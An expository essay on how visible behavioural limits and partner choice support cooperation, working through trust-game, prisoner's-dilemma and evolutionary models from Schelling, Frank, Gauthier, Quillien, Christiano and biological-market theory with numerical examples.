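# Partner Choice and Visible Limits on Behaviour as a Route to Cooperation

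## Why an agent can gain by being unable to cheat

Cooperation often fails because each party could do better by cheating the other, and each knows it. An agent that cannot or will not cheat may therefore have an advantage, since others have less to fear from dealing with it. Economists, evolutionary biologists and philosophers have long studied this possibility, and researchers who work on artificial agents have taken it up more recently. A behavioural limit is an action that an agent will not take even when it would benefit from doing so at that moment. The limit may come from the agent's character, a contract it has signed or its design. Because the agent sometimes passes up a gain, the puzzle is how the limit could still leave it better off overall.

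### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of cheating is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. To defect is to gain at a partner's expense when cooperation would have left both better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) illustrates the game with an exchange of caps. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and both would rather have two caps than one. Each decides separately whether to hand over their cap or keep it.

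Suppose Rose and Bill each value their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. If they swap, each ends with 2, and if both keep their caps, each has 1. If Rose hands hers over and Bill keeps his, Bill has 3 and Rose has 0. Game theorists call these payoffs the temptation (T = 3), the reward (R = 2), the punishment (P = 1) and the sucker's payoff (S = 0), and any game of this form with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Bill gets 1 more by keeping his cap, whether Rose gives hers (3 rather than 2) or keeps it (1 rather than 0). The same is true for Rose, so they both keep their caps and end with 1 each when they could have had 2.

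A limit on Bill alone would not help him. If Rose knows that he must hand over his cap whatever she does, she still does better by keeping hers, and he ends up with no cap. A limit helps the agent who has it only if knowing about it can change a decision the other party still has to make, such as whether to move first or whether to deal with this agent at all.

### A trust game with 3 euros

*Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) introduced the trust game, which includes such a decision. A small version shows the mechanism. One player, the trustor, has 3 euros and can send all or none of it to a second player, the trustee. If the trustor sends the money, it doubles to 6 euros, and the trustee chooses to return 0, 2, 4 or 6 of them.

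| What happens | Trustor ends with | Trustee ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Trustor sends nothing | 3 | 0 |
| Trustor sends 3, trustee returns 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Trustor sends 3, trustee returns 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Trustor sends 3, trustee returns 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Trustor sends 3, trustee returns 6 | 6 | 0 |

Game theorists solve such games by backward induction. They work out what a player who cares only about money would do at the last decision, then work backward, assuming that everyone foresees the later choices. Here the trustee decides last. He would have 6 euros and would do best by keeping them all. The trustor foresees this and keeps her 3 euros, since sending them would leave her with nothing. The trustee ends with 0 because he would have kept everything if she had sent the money.

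Now suppose that the trustee is bound to return 4 euros and that the trustor knows it. She sends her money because she will end up with 4 euros instead of 3, and he ends up with 2 instead of nothing. When he has to repay her, this limit costs him 4 euros, but before she decides, it is worth 2 euros to him. The limit only helps him if it makes him return more than 3 euros. If he were bound to return only 2, she would keep her money.

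If there is also a second trustee, who has no limit, the trustor can send her 3 euros to either trustee or to neither. She expects 4 back from the trustee with the limit and 0 from the other, so she picks the one with the limit, who earns 2 euros while his rival earns nothing. The rival could also have returned 4 euros, but the trustor doesn't choose him because he could have returned nothing and would have done so.

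In experiments, people send and return money, contrary to the backward-induction solution. In *The determinants of trust* (2024), Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues had 7,236 people in six countries play a version in which both players began with 10 units of money and any transfer was tripled. Trustors sent 60 per cent of their money on average, and trustees returned 34 per cent of what they then had. An earlier meta-analysis of 84 experiments found 50 and 37 per cent. Berg and colleagues designed their original experiment to exclude repeated play, contracts and threats of punishment, so many people evidently return money when nothing external compels them to.

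That is some evidence that limits exist, but not that they benefit the people who have them. The players in the six-country study were anonymous, so nobody could pick out a trustworthy partner and reward him. Some of the sending may not have reflected trust. Kovacs and colleagues found that the best predictor of both how much people sent and how much they returned was how much they gave away in a separate task where the recipient made no decision.

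### Two ways for a limit to pay

With a single trustee, the limit benefits the trustee because the trustor sends money that she would otherwise have kept. With two trustees, it also benefits the trustee who has it by getting that trustee chosen over the other. These effects often occur together, but one can occur without the other.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) described a union that wants a wage of $2 and expects management to counter with $1.60. Before the talks, its leaders stir up the members until the negotiators could not accept less than $2 even if they wished to. This limit strengthens the union against a management that has nobody else to bargain with, but an employer who could hire elsewhere would have good reason to avoid such a union. A limit against conceding thus works on partners who have no alternative and tends to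 drive away those who do, whereas a limit against cheating can work on both kinds of partner. Both limits rest on the same idea, for which Schelling quotes his own formula in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a later commentary on the book: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

An agent can deal with a cheat through partner control, which means changing its current partner's behaviour by reciprocating or punishing, or through partner choice, which means selecting, refusing or leaving partners. The value of partner choice depends on the agent's outside option, which is what it gets if it refuses or leaves its current partner. In the trust game with one trustee, the trustor's outside option is the 3 euros she already has.

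Hammerstein and Noë (2016), in *Biological trade and markets*, write that biologists long explained cooperation with models of partner control "without outside options", in which two individuals must keep interacting and can only respond to each other's moves. They regard partner choice as an extension of these models. Leaving a partner harms it much as retaliating does, so leaving is also a means of control. Partner choice adds competition among those who offer the same thing. It also changes the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an optional version in which either player can opt out, and both then receive a payoff between those for mutual defection (P) and mutual cooperation (R). Mutual defection is no longer stable in that game, because a player who faces a defector does better by leaving.

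When people choose a partner, they seem to give more weight to intentions and less to outcomes than when they discipline one. Martin and Cushman (2015), in *To Punish or to Leave*, had students divide $4 by rolling one of two dice. The "fair" die produced an even split two times in three, and the "selfish" die gave everything to the roller two times in three, so a good intention could lead to a bad outcome and a bad intention to a good one. Of the 31 recipients who could add to or subtract from the roller's pay, 14 responded to the choice of die and 14 to how the money was split. Of another 31, who could stay with the roller for a second round or switch to someone else, 24 responded to the choice of die and 8 to the outcome.

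This is what one would expect if choosers care about what a partner will probably do next, since a behavioural limit determines that. But the experiment made this unusually easy to see, because recipients knew for certain which die had produced each result. Nobody supplies that information outside a laboratory.

### Promises, habits and reputations

A behavioural limit is different from a promise. iCog's essay *How can I credibly commit to others* defines making a commitment as an act that aims to influence another agent by changing her expectations. Promising is one such act, and anyone can do it. The trustee without a limit can promise to return 4 euros and then keep all 6. In a stricter sense, commitment means being bound, by disposition, contract or construction, to an act that will later be against one's immediate interest.

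Schelling found an example of the stricter kind in company law, which gives corporations a "right" to be sued. A firm that creditors can take to court can borrow money and sign contracts because its promises are legally enforceable.

Habits differ from limits, because a limit by definition still holds when the agent would gain by cheating. A trustee may have returned small sums for years without ever holding a sum worth stealing. His record shows how he behaves when the stakes are low, but not what he would do if the sum were large and he could leave town with it.

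An agent's reputation is the information possible partners have about its past conduct, so other people hold it, not the agent. Partners can learn from it that an agent has a limit. Reputation can also substitute for a limit, since an agent with no scruples may repay its debts to protect its name. Schelling called the pledge of one's reputation a potent means of commitment and sometimes the only one, but he added that it needs publicity. The pledge has no force where others cannot observe the outcome, and an agent that was honest only to protect its name then has no reason to be honest.

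### Three requirements

The mechanism works only if the limit is real, others can recognise it, and they are free to act on what they see.

A real limit is harder to secure than it seems. The trustee in the example earns 0 if the trustor sees that he is free to keep everything, and 2 if he is bound to return 4. He would earn 6 if he could look bound and then keep everything. An agent that gains from a real limit would gain more, at least once, from a convincing imitation. This creates an incentive for mimics, agents that display the signs of a limit they do not have. Even an agent that sincerely wants a limit may be unable to acquire one. Schelling's example is a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go. The prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him, but both men know that once free he will have every reason to inform. Schelling suggests that the prisoner might confess to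 something, or do something in front of his captor, that would expose him to blackmail if he ever talked.

Recognition need not be perfect, and the trust game shows how reliable it must be. Suppose the trustor thinks that a trustee will return 4 euros with probability p and otherwise nothing. If she sends her 3 euros, she gets back 4p euros on average, which is a gain only if p is greater than three quarters. Now suppose trustees with and without the limit look exactly alike. If fewer than three quarters have it, trustors send nothing and the limit earns nothing. If more than three quarters have it, trustors send money to everyone, and trustees with the limit end with 2 euros while the others end with 6. An undetectable limit therefore never benefits the trustee who has it. Much depends on whether agents with a limit can give evidence of it that others would lose by faking, a question that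 the theory of costly signals addresses.

A trustor's freedom to act depends on her outside option. If she had to hand her money to the next trustee in the queue, she could recognise a cheat and still lose everything to him. A poor outside option has a milder effect of the same kind, because the worse it is, the less restraint a trustee has to show for her to accept him. For example, if a thief were sure to take 2 of any 3 euros she kept at home, her outside option would be worth only 1 euro, and she would accept a trustee who returned 2 and kept 4.

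*Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection are calibrated by estimates of how easily others can switch partners* (2022) reports that participants reciprocated more, and punished less, the more opportunities they thought others had to form new relationships. When participants had the choice, they preferred to stay with partners who reciprocated and to leave partners who punished them. These results are more about the freedom to leave than about limits on behaviour. Someone who treats partners well because they could go elsewhere is responding to an incentive, and might behave quite differently if those partners couldn't leave.

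### Four accounts of the mechanism

Theorists disagree about why being unable to cheat helps an agent. The economist Robert Frank and the philosopher David Gauthier emphasise commitment itself, arguing that a disposition not to cheat benefits its owner because others can at least partly detect it and treat the owner accordingly. Others emphasise competition for partners. According to *Free to choose* (2022), Baumard, André and Sperber proposed that the freedom to leave an exploitative partner for a better one shaped human morality. A third explanation is that people trust those who refuse even to consider a temptation, since someone who weighs it each time may one day give in. The last relies on enforcement, either through agreements that penalise a breach or, among computer programs, through code that each side can read before it acts.

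## The view that the commitment itself does the work

Schelling's kidnapped prisoner needed something outside himself to bind him, such as a shameful secret that his captor could reveal. Later writers apply the same reasoning to character. They argue that it can bind a person as blackmail or a contract would, provided that others can see it. The person loses something each time they act on a limit, but other people behave differently once they know about it, and the person can gain more from this than they lose.

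The economist Robert Frank gave this view its best-known form. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, begins with blushing, which may expose a lie and embarrass the liar. But where people need to trust each other, being a known blusher can be a great advantage. Economists usually take people's tastes as given, whereas Frank's model derives them from how useful they are when people must commit themselves to actions that will later seem unattractive. The resulting tastes are very different from those in conventional models.

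His book *Passions Within Reason* (1988) applies the idea to emotions in general. In Collins's summary (2012, *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*), guilt can keep a person from cheating when a cool calculation favours it, and anger can make him punish a cheat when the same calculation favours doing nothing. An emotion suits this role because it changes what a person wants at the moment of temptation and may also show in his face or voice.

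Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, make the broadest claim for commitment. Most models explain the evolution of cooperation by repeated interactions or by population structure, which often means that relatives interact. But human hunter-gatherers are about as closely related within their groups as chimpanzees or gorillas, and their interactions are no more repeated, so neither factor explains why humans cooperate more. Akdeniz and van Veelen suggest that humans play different games. People make a living by planning ahead and working together, which involves sequences of choices where the last person to act can cheat those who acted before. Cooperation breaks down in such games unless people can commit themselves.

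On this account, commitment does not require repeated meetings or relatedness. It does not require a choice of partners either, because it can also change how an existing partner behaves, as it did in the trust game with a single trustee. The comparison with apes is suggestive but not conclusive, because humans differ from apes in many other ways. Akdeniz and van Veelen themselves discuss a competing explanation, in which shared norms make human groups more uniform in behaviour than in genes, so that selection can favour cooperative groups.

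### Why cheats survive among honest people

If a visible conscience is so valuable, dishonest people should have died out. Frank argues that they survive because checking a partner's character takes effort, and honest people stop checking once nearly everyone they meet is honest.

Suppose a population consists of cooperators and defectors. Two cooperators who work together earn 4 each, and two defectors earn 2 each. When a defector works with a cooperator, the defector earns 6 and the cooperator earns 0. The types look alike at first glance, but a cooperator can give up 1 to inspect the candidates and then pair with another cooperator. Let h be the share of cooperators in the population.

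A cooperator who inspects earns 4 − 1 = 3. One who works with whoever comes along meets another cooperator with probability h, so earns 4h on average. The two amounts are equal when h = 3/4, so cooperators inspect as long as they make up less than three quarters of the population.

| Share of cooperators | Cooperator who inspects | Cooperator who does not | Average defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 3 | 1 | 2 (cooperators inspect) |
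| 1/2 | 3 | 2 | 2 (cooperators inspect) |
| 3/4 | 3 | 3 | 2 to 5, depending on how many inspect |
| 9/10 | 3 | 3.6 | 5.6 (cooperators do not inspect) |

When cooperators make up less than three quarters of the population, they inspect potential partners, so defectors can only work with each other. Defectors then earn 2 while cooperators earn 3, and the share of cooperators grows. Above three quarters, cooperators stop inspecting, and a defector earns 6h + 2(1 − h) = 4h + 2, which is always 2 more than a cooperator earns. The share of defectors then grows. Neither type disappears, because cooperators inspect only when defectors are common enough. The teaching site Living Economics makes the same point about Frank's theory, that the high payoffs of consistently honest people leave room for defectors to exploit them.

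The proportion of cooperators depends on how much inspecting a partner reduces a cooperator's payoff. If inspection didn't reduce it at all, cooperators would always inspect and defectors would die out. If inspection reduced it by 0.4, cooperators would stop inspecting once they made up nine tenths of the population instead of three quarters. Each cooperator gains an extra 2 from working with another, so if inspection reduced the payoff by more than 2, a cooperator who inspected would end with less than the 2 that defectors earn from one another, and cooperation would collapse.

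The example also assumes that a single payment covers the whole search. A cooperator might instead pay 0.5 for each candidate she inspects, and she would inspect 1/h candidates on average before finding another cooperator. If a quarter of the population are cooperators, she inspects four candidates on average at a total cost of 2, which leaves her with 2, the same as a defector. If cooperators made up a smaller share of the population, they would earn less than defectors and their share would shrink. The model is therefore better at explaining how honesty survives than how it began.

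### When it pays to adopt a constraint

In Frank's account, cooperators have a conscience whether or not they want one, whereas the philosopher David Gauthier set out to show that a self-interested person would have reason to adopt one. *Morals by agreement* (Gauthier, 1992; first published in 1986) defends morality as a rational and impartial constraint on the pursuit of one's own interest. Economists identify rationality with the pursuit of that interest, so it is hard to see how a constraint on it could be rational. Gauthier's starting point is that when each person directly maximises their own interest, everyone often ends up worse off than they needed to be.

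Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser does whatever benefits her most at the time. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she believes are constrained too, even when she could gain by cheating them, and defects against the rest. Gauthier assumes that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not perfectly.

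Whether constrained or straightforward agents do better depends on three quantities. Let p be the probability that two constrained agents who meet recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the probability that a constrained agent who meets a straightforward one misjudges him and lets him exploit her. Let r be the share of constrained agents in the population. An agent earns 1 from exploiting a partner, 2/3 from mutual cooperation, 1/3 from mutual defection and 0 from being exploited.

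Agents who do not cooperate earn 1/3 each, so this is the baseline. A constrained agent earns 1/3 more when she meets another constrained agent and they recognise each other, which happens with probability rp. She loses 1/3 when a straightforward agent fools her, which happens with probability (1 − r)q. A straightforward agent earns 2/3 more than the baseline when he fools a constrained one, which happens with probability rq. Their average payoffs are:

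- Constrained: 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3
- Straightforward: 1/3 + 2rq/3

The constrained agent does better if rp − (1 − r)q > 2rq. Moving the terms with q to one side gives rp > (1 + r)q, and dividing by rq gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > 1 + 1/r

If half the population is constrained (r = 1/2), constrained agents do better than straightforward ones only when their chance of recognising each other (p) is more than three times their chance of being fooled by a straightforward agent (q). If they are fooled 20 per cent of the time, they must recognise each other more than 60 per cent of the time. If they recognise each other 80 per cent of the time, they average 0.43 and straightforward agents average 0.40. At 50 per cent, their average falls to 0.38.

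The condition is harder to meet when constrained agents are rare. If only one agent in ten is constrained, p must be more than eleven times q, and even when nearly everyone is constrained, p must be about twice q. Guessing can't meet the condition. Agents who accepted half of all partners at random would cooperate with their own kind only a quarter of the time, since both would have to accept, while straightforward agents would fool them half the time.

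Gauthier's population also behaves differently from Frank's. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, constrained agents do better than cheats only if they make up more than half the population. They would take over above that share and die out below it, so there is no stable mixture. This is because Gauthier keeps p and q fixed however rare cheats become, whereas Frank's cooperators stop inspecting when cheats are rare and so become easier to fool.

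Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improves Gauthier's argument by allowing for accidental exploitation and discussing which values the measures of translucency can take. But he finds the argument defective as an account of strategic choice, because it may apply only to a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers. This is a serious problem because the condition takes r as given. If everyone else is also choosing a disposition, r depends on their choices, and nobody can tell whether constraint will benefit them without predicting what the others will choose.

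The philosopher Peter Danielson raised a different problem in *Artificial Morality* (1992), for which he wrote such agents as computer programs and had them play against each other. Gauthier's conditional cooperator also cooperates with agents that would cooperate no matter what it did. Danielson's "reciprocal cooperator" exploits those agents and cooperates only when its partner's cooperation depends on its own. With Gauthier's payoffs, it would earn 1 from each unconditional cooperator instead of 2/3. Self-interest therefore supports only as much constraint as partners require, which is less than most people mean by morality.

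### Gifts that show an intention to stay

Frank and Gauthier assume that observers can partly read an agent's disposition. In *Evolution of conditional and unconditional commitment*, Quillien (2020) asks whether agents might evolve to give up some payoff to advertise their intentions. In the model, two agents each choose whether to stay in a relationship or walk away. If both stay, each receives a value between 0 and 1 that the other cannot see. An agent who stays while the partner walks away gets nothing. An agent who walks away always gets an outside option, w.

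Even agents who would both gain by staying may fail to do so. Suppose w is 0.3. An agent sure that its partner would stay would do the same if it valued the relationship at more than 0.3. But partners who follow that rule stay only 70 per cent of the time, so the agent should stay only if it values the relationship at more than 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Partners who reason the same way stay only 57 per cent of the time, which raises the threshold to about 0.53. The threshold keeps rising until nobody stays. Quillien shows that this happens whenever w is above one quarter. Below that level, populations can settle into a state where some agents stay. With w at 0.16, for example, agents stay if they value the relationship at more than 0.2.

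Quillien then lets both agents send a gift before they decide. The result depends on the sender's loss from giving the gift, and would be the same if the receiver gained nothing. An agent who plans to walk away gets w whatever its partner does, so it would only lose by sending a gift. Only agents who may stay have a reason to send one, so a gift is an honest signal that the sender may stay.

Two conventions turn out to be stable. Under conditional commitment, a gift means that the sender will stay only if it receives a gift too. Under unconditional commitment, it means that the sender will stay in any case. Cheap gifts favour the conditional convention and costly gifts the unconditional one:

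| Cost of a gift | Conditional commitment is stable if w is below | Unconditional commitment is stable if w is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.475 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.40 |

Quillien also simulated populations that began with agents who never sent gifts and always walked away. Gifts that reduced the sender's payoff evolved when the reduction was small enough and the outside option was neither too high nor too low. As in the analysis, populations tended towards conditional commitment when the reduction was small and unconditional commitment when it was large. Free signals also helped populations start cooperating, but they could not sustain much cooperation once w was well above one quarter. Nothing selects against agents who send a free signal and then walk away, so the signal eventually stops carrying information.

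These results support the claim that costly acts can make intentions credible. They offer less support for the claim that binding oneself is advantageous, because Quillien's agents never act against their own interest. For example, under the unconditional convention, with w at 0.3 and a gift costing 0.05, an agent sends a gift only if it values the relationship at more than about 0.67. If it receives no gift in return, its partner will still stay with a probability of about 0.56, so staying is worth at least 0.37 to the agent, more than the 0.3 it could get by leaving. The gift shows that the agent already had a reason to stay. A trustee who returns 4 euros he could keep has no such reason, unless it comes from his conscience.

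### Why keep the limit when the moment comes?

Critics of the commitment view argue that a rational agent would drop the limit as soon as it went against the agent's interests. In the trust game, the trustee has nothing more to gain from his honest disposition once the trustor has sent her money. If she foresees that he will drop it, she won't send any.

Gauthier answers that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, notes that constrained maximisation departs from conventional game theory, which assumes that a player chooses the best available act at every point. Gauthier gives people a good reason to want to be constrained, but it is less clear that he gives them a reason to return the 4 euros if they could drop the constraint once the money arrived.

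Frank's version does not need that step, because guilt changes the value of the options. Suppose the trustee would feel so guilty about keeping the 4 euros that he would pay 5 euros to avoid the feeling. He would then prefer to return the money, even at the last moment, and doing so would not be irrational under any theory of rationality. A review of Frank's book in The New York Review of Books gave a similar example. During apartheid, a shopper might refuse to buy a South African melon, even if she is convinced that the boycott will achieve nothing, simply because she does not want to buy something produced under such unjust conditions.

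This answer works only if people cannot switch their guilt off, and it does not explain how such guilt could evolve in competition with mimics. Akdeniz and van Veelen concede the problem but propose setting it aside and looking at how people behave. People return money in trust games and turn down unfair offers at their own expense, so the capacity for commitment has apparently evolved somehow. This is a fair reply to the claim that commitment is impossible, but it does not show that observers can recognise commitment, which the mechanism also requires.

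### The price of integrity for a consequentialist

Unselfish people can face the same problem. A consequentialist judges acts by how good their consequences are for everyone, so she seems bound to break a promise whenever breaking it would do more good. Others may therefore hesitate to rely on her, which makes it harder for her to do good.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a remedy in *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016). He still picks the action whose consequences he likes best, but when he considers an action, he pretends that choosing it would cause everyone to know that he is the kind of person who chooses it. Suppose a friend has told him a secret and he could do some good by passing it on. If the friend had known he would do that, the friend might never have told him, and he counts this as a harm of passing it on. That harm is usually larger than the good he could do.

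People cannot see his future choices, but Christiano argues that they judge him in ways that have a similar effect, such as by his past conduct, his reputation, the behaviour of people like him and their impression of his character. He also argues that a low chance of getting caught changes less than one might think. If others would detect one act half the time and another only 5 per cent of the time, anyone trying to deter the second act needs a penalty ten times as large. Observers also have only a tenth as much evidence about how people behave in the second case, so each discovery counts for more. And people are especially suspicious of those who cheat when they are unlikely to get caught. If he would lose 10 units of trust when caught in the first case and 100 in the second, his expected loss would be 5 units in both.

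Christiano thinks the best level of this kind of integrity for him personally would be close to 100 per cent, and he rounds it up, giving up a little value to help those around him. He still treats a promise as one consideration among others rather than as inviolable, and says he would probably lie if declining to answer a question would itself reveal what he wanted to hide. A partner who wants a limit in the strict sense may find this unsatisfying, since Christiano still weighs each case and could misjudge it.

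One reader objected that an ideal utilitarian would already consider the effects on her reputation, so she would not need a separate idea of integrity. Christiano replied with Parfit's hitchhiker, a standard example in which a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if she can tell that he will pay her once they reach town. Paying no longer does the traveller any good once he is in town, so someone who considers only the future effects of each act would not pay, and the driver, foreseeing this, would leave him in the desert. The example assumes that the driver can read the traveller's character.

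Six years later Christiano still broadly endorsed the post, but with less conviction. He thought his earlier attempts to justify ordinary moral norms by their consequences had involved some motivated reasoning. He was also more hesitant about retaliation. In 2016, if people wronged him because they expected no bad consequences, he was willing to harm them even if the harm did no direct good. He now mostly limited retaliation to people who had accepted the risk in advance, for example by signing a contract or putting down a deposit.

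A more radical response would be to give up consequentialism because doing so has better consequences. Venkatesh (2022), in *Is act-consequentialism self-effacing?*, examines an argument for this suggested by Derek Parfit and Peter Railton. He concludes that it fails for individuals but that a slightly different argument may succeed for groups. This fits how trust often works, since people who cannot read an individual's motives may judge her by her group.

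### Commitment that helps only the committed

The limits discussed so far have mostly been on cheating, and they benefit both sides. The same mechanism can also reward limits that benefit only the individual who has them. Akdeniz and van Veelen illustrate this with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything.

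Suppose a proposer and a responder have 4 euros to divide in whole euros. A responder who cares only about money will accept 1 euro, since the alternative is nothing, so a proposer who foresees this will offer no more. If the proposer knows that the responder will reject anything below 2 euros, he does best to offer 2. A responder known to reject anything below 3 would get 3, because the proposer would still prefer 1 euro to nothing. The limit changes only how the 4 euros are divided, whereas in the trust game a trustee's commitment to return 4 euros raised the total from 3 euros to 6.

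Commitment can also destroy value. If the proposer can't bring himself to offer more than 1 euro and the responder can't bring herself to accept less than 2, both get nothing. Akdeniz and van Veelen accept this and argue that commitments can evolve even when they harm the common good. They think this counts in the theory's favour, because it would explain anger and the taste for revenge as well as honesty. A theory that explained only kindness would have trouble explaining why people reject low offers, since a rejection leaves both players poorer.

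Another explanation for rejections is that natural selection acts only weakly against responders who turn down very small offers, because they lose little by doing so. If random mutation keeps producing such responders, proposers may evolve to make larger offers. Akdeniz and van Veelen reply that, unless selection is weak, mutation rates would have to be unreasonably high to produce offers as large as those in experiments. They also point out that participants reject offers to get even, knowing that it costs them money. This makes it unlikely that rejections are simply mistakes, but it doesn't show that the willingness to reject evolved because proposers could see it.

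Partner choice changes the value of a commitment to reject low offers. Suppose a proposer with 4 euros to divide can choose between a responder who accepts 1 euro and one who insists on 2. He chooses the first and keeps 3 euros, and the more demanding responder gets nothing. As Akdeniz and van Veelen note, proposers prefer responders who reject less, whereas trustors prefer trustees who return more.

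## The view that competition for partners does the work

In the trust game with two trustees, the trustor picked the one who was bound to return 4 euros. She would have done just as well with a trustee who had no scruples but returned 4 euros because he wanted her to come back. Some biologists and psychologists therefore argue that cooperation does not need commitment. If people can leave cheats and look for cooperators, they will benefit from cooperating, whether they do it out of conscience or self-interest.

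The argument grew out of the theory of biological markets, which Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein developed in the 1990s. In a biological market, organisms exchange services or resources, and those that offer the same thing compete for partners. Hammerstein and Noë stress that other species have no police or courts to enforce a bargain. Among them, a trade can last only if each party does best by keeping to it. The possibility of switching partners often ensures that this condition is met.

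The Hawaiian bobtail squid, for example, feeds luminous bacteria in an organ on its underside, and their light hides its silhouette from animals below. Every day the squid expels 90 to 95 per cent of the bacteria. It also eliminates those that stay dark, by a mechanism that biologists do not fully understand. Bacteria that produce light therefore do better than those that save energy by staying dark, without needing anything like a conscience.

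Some of Hammerstein and Noë's examples are harder to separate from commitment. Bullhorn acacias feed and shelter ants that defend them against herbivores. The trees' nectar contains almost no sucrose, and the ants have lost the ability to digest sucrose, so they depend on these trees for food. This physical dependence binds the ants to their partner much as a contract would.

### Leaving a cheat

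Suppose two partners each decide, in every round, whether to pay 1 to give the other 3. Two cooperators earn 2 each, and two defectors earn nothing. If a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone leaves a defector after one round and finds a new partner at no cost. Half of the people they meet are cooperators, and cooperators who find each other stay together.

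A cooperator meets one defector on average before she finds another cooperator. That meeting lowers her total by 3, because she loses 1 instead of earning 2, so she expects about 2n − 3 over n rounds. A defector has a new partner every round, half of whom cooperate, so he expects 1.5n. The cooperator does better if 2n − 3 > 1.5n, or n > 6. Her exact expected total is slightly above 2n − 3, because a cooperator who keeps meeting defectors stops losing when the game ends, so she already does slightly better than the defector at six rounds.

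| Rounds | Cooperator expects | Defector expects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 9.05 | 9 |
| 10 | 17 | 15 |
| 20 | 37 | 30 |

On this view, cooperators only have to notice what their partner did in the last round, whereas Frank's and Gauthier's had to judge a stranger's character before dealing with him. As a result, they lose something to each defector they meet, so the mechanism needs relationships that last long enough to make up for the loss.

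Partner choice also stops working when cooperators are too easy to find. If 60 per cent of the people a defector meets are cooperators, he earns 1.8 per round, and it takes about ten rounds for cooperating to earn more than defecting. If two thirds are cooperators, he earns 2 per round, as much as a cooperator with a permanent partner, so cooperating never earns more than defecting.

### Who is still looking for a partner

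So far the example has assumed that half of the people looking for a partner are cooperators. But cooperators stop looking once they find each other, while defectors are always looking. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) models this with pairs that stay together until one partner leaves or chance separates them. Everyone without a partner enters a common pool and meets someone from it at random, knowing nothing about that person's past.

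Suppose the payoffs are the same, half the population are cooperators, and chance separates two cooperators after nine rounds on average. At the start of a typical round, two thirds of the cooperators already have a lasting partner. The remaining third are in the pool with all the defectors, so cooperators make up only a quarter of the pool. Defectors then earn 0.75 per round on average, and cooperators earn 1.25. If everyone had to change partners every round, defectors would earn 1.5 and cooperators 0.5.

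With these numbers, cooperators do better than defectors when they make up between about 10 and 90 per cent of the population. If they are rarer, they lose too much before they find each other. Above 90 per cent, the pool fills with cooperators whose partnerships have ended by chance, so a defector can find a new victim in most rounds. Cooperation therefore needs a minimum number of cooperators to get started, as in Gauthier's model, and some cheats always survive, as in Frank's.

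Graser and colleagues explain that cheats can always invade a population in which everyone cooperates from the first round, because a newcomer who defects and then leaves gets the highest possible payoff from each partner. A population can protect itself if new partners withhold cooperation in the first round and then cooperate only with someone who stays. With the payoffs above, a cheat then earns 0 in one round for every round in which he earns 3, an average of 1.5. Two cooperators earn nothing in the first round and 2 in each later round, so they average more than 1.5 if they stay together for more than four rounds.

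Leaving also has a disadvantage compared with retaliating. Someone who stays with a defector and defects in return keeps the defector's payoff at 0, while someone who leaves frees him to exploit the next person. To find out which effect was larger, Graser and colleagues simulated populations of 100 individuals, each following a simple program that mutation could change. In some simulations the programs could only cooperate or defect, and in others they could also leave. Averaged over a wide range of conditions, programs cooperated 42 per cent more when they could leave. The figure depends on the range of conditions chosen, but being able to leave did not reduce cooperation under any of them.

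One reason is the sorting just described. Another is that populations in which everyone defected became cooperative sooner. Where nobody cooperates, someone who leaves after every round does no worse than someone who stays, so leaving can spread by chance. Once leaving is normal, two people who both stay can each take the other's staying as a sign of willingness to cooperate.

### When partners are hard to replace

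Making partners harder to replace can help cooperation at first, because defectors have to replace them more often. Suppose that finding each new partner after the first reduces a player's payoff by 0.5, and that half of the people available are cooperators. A cooperator loses this amount about once on average, while a defector loses it every round, so cooperation gives the higher payoff from four rounds instead of six.

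The threat to leave disappears when finding a new partner reduces a cooperator's payoff too much. Suppose a cooperator discovers, with three rounds left, that her partner is a defector. With a new partner, she would gain 6 if he cooperated and lose 1 if he defected, an average gain of 2.5 if both are equally likely. If finding him reduces her payoff by more than that, she will stay and stop cooperating, so she still has partner control but loses the protection of partner choice.

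Someone who leaves a partner may lose only the time it takes to find another. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* describes a model in which individuals should be picky if they meet new partners quickly and partnerships last a long time, but should accept almost anyone if meetings are rare and partnerships short. Suppose someone has 20 rounds left with a partner who keeps most of the gains and leaves her 1 per round, when a fair partner would leave her 2. If she could find a fair partner after two rounds without income, leaving would bring her 36 instead of 20. If the search took ten rounds, she would earn 20 either way. A partner who knows that her search would take that long has little reason to treat her better.

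### How high standards and generosity evolve together

The examples take for granted that people refuse bad partners. But refusing is only worthwhile if there are better partners to find, and it is only worthwhile to be one if others refuse bad partners. In 2008 the mathematician John McNamara and colleagues published a model of how cooperativeness and choosiness might evolve together. As Sattary (2008) describes it in *Want to keep your partner?*, an individual's cooperativeness is how much effort it puts into helping its partner, and its choosiness is the lowest cooperativeness it will accept. An individual whose partner falls below that level leaves and looks for another, even though searching reduces its fitness.

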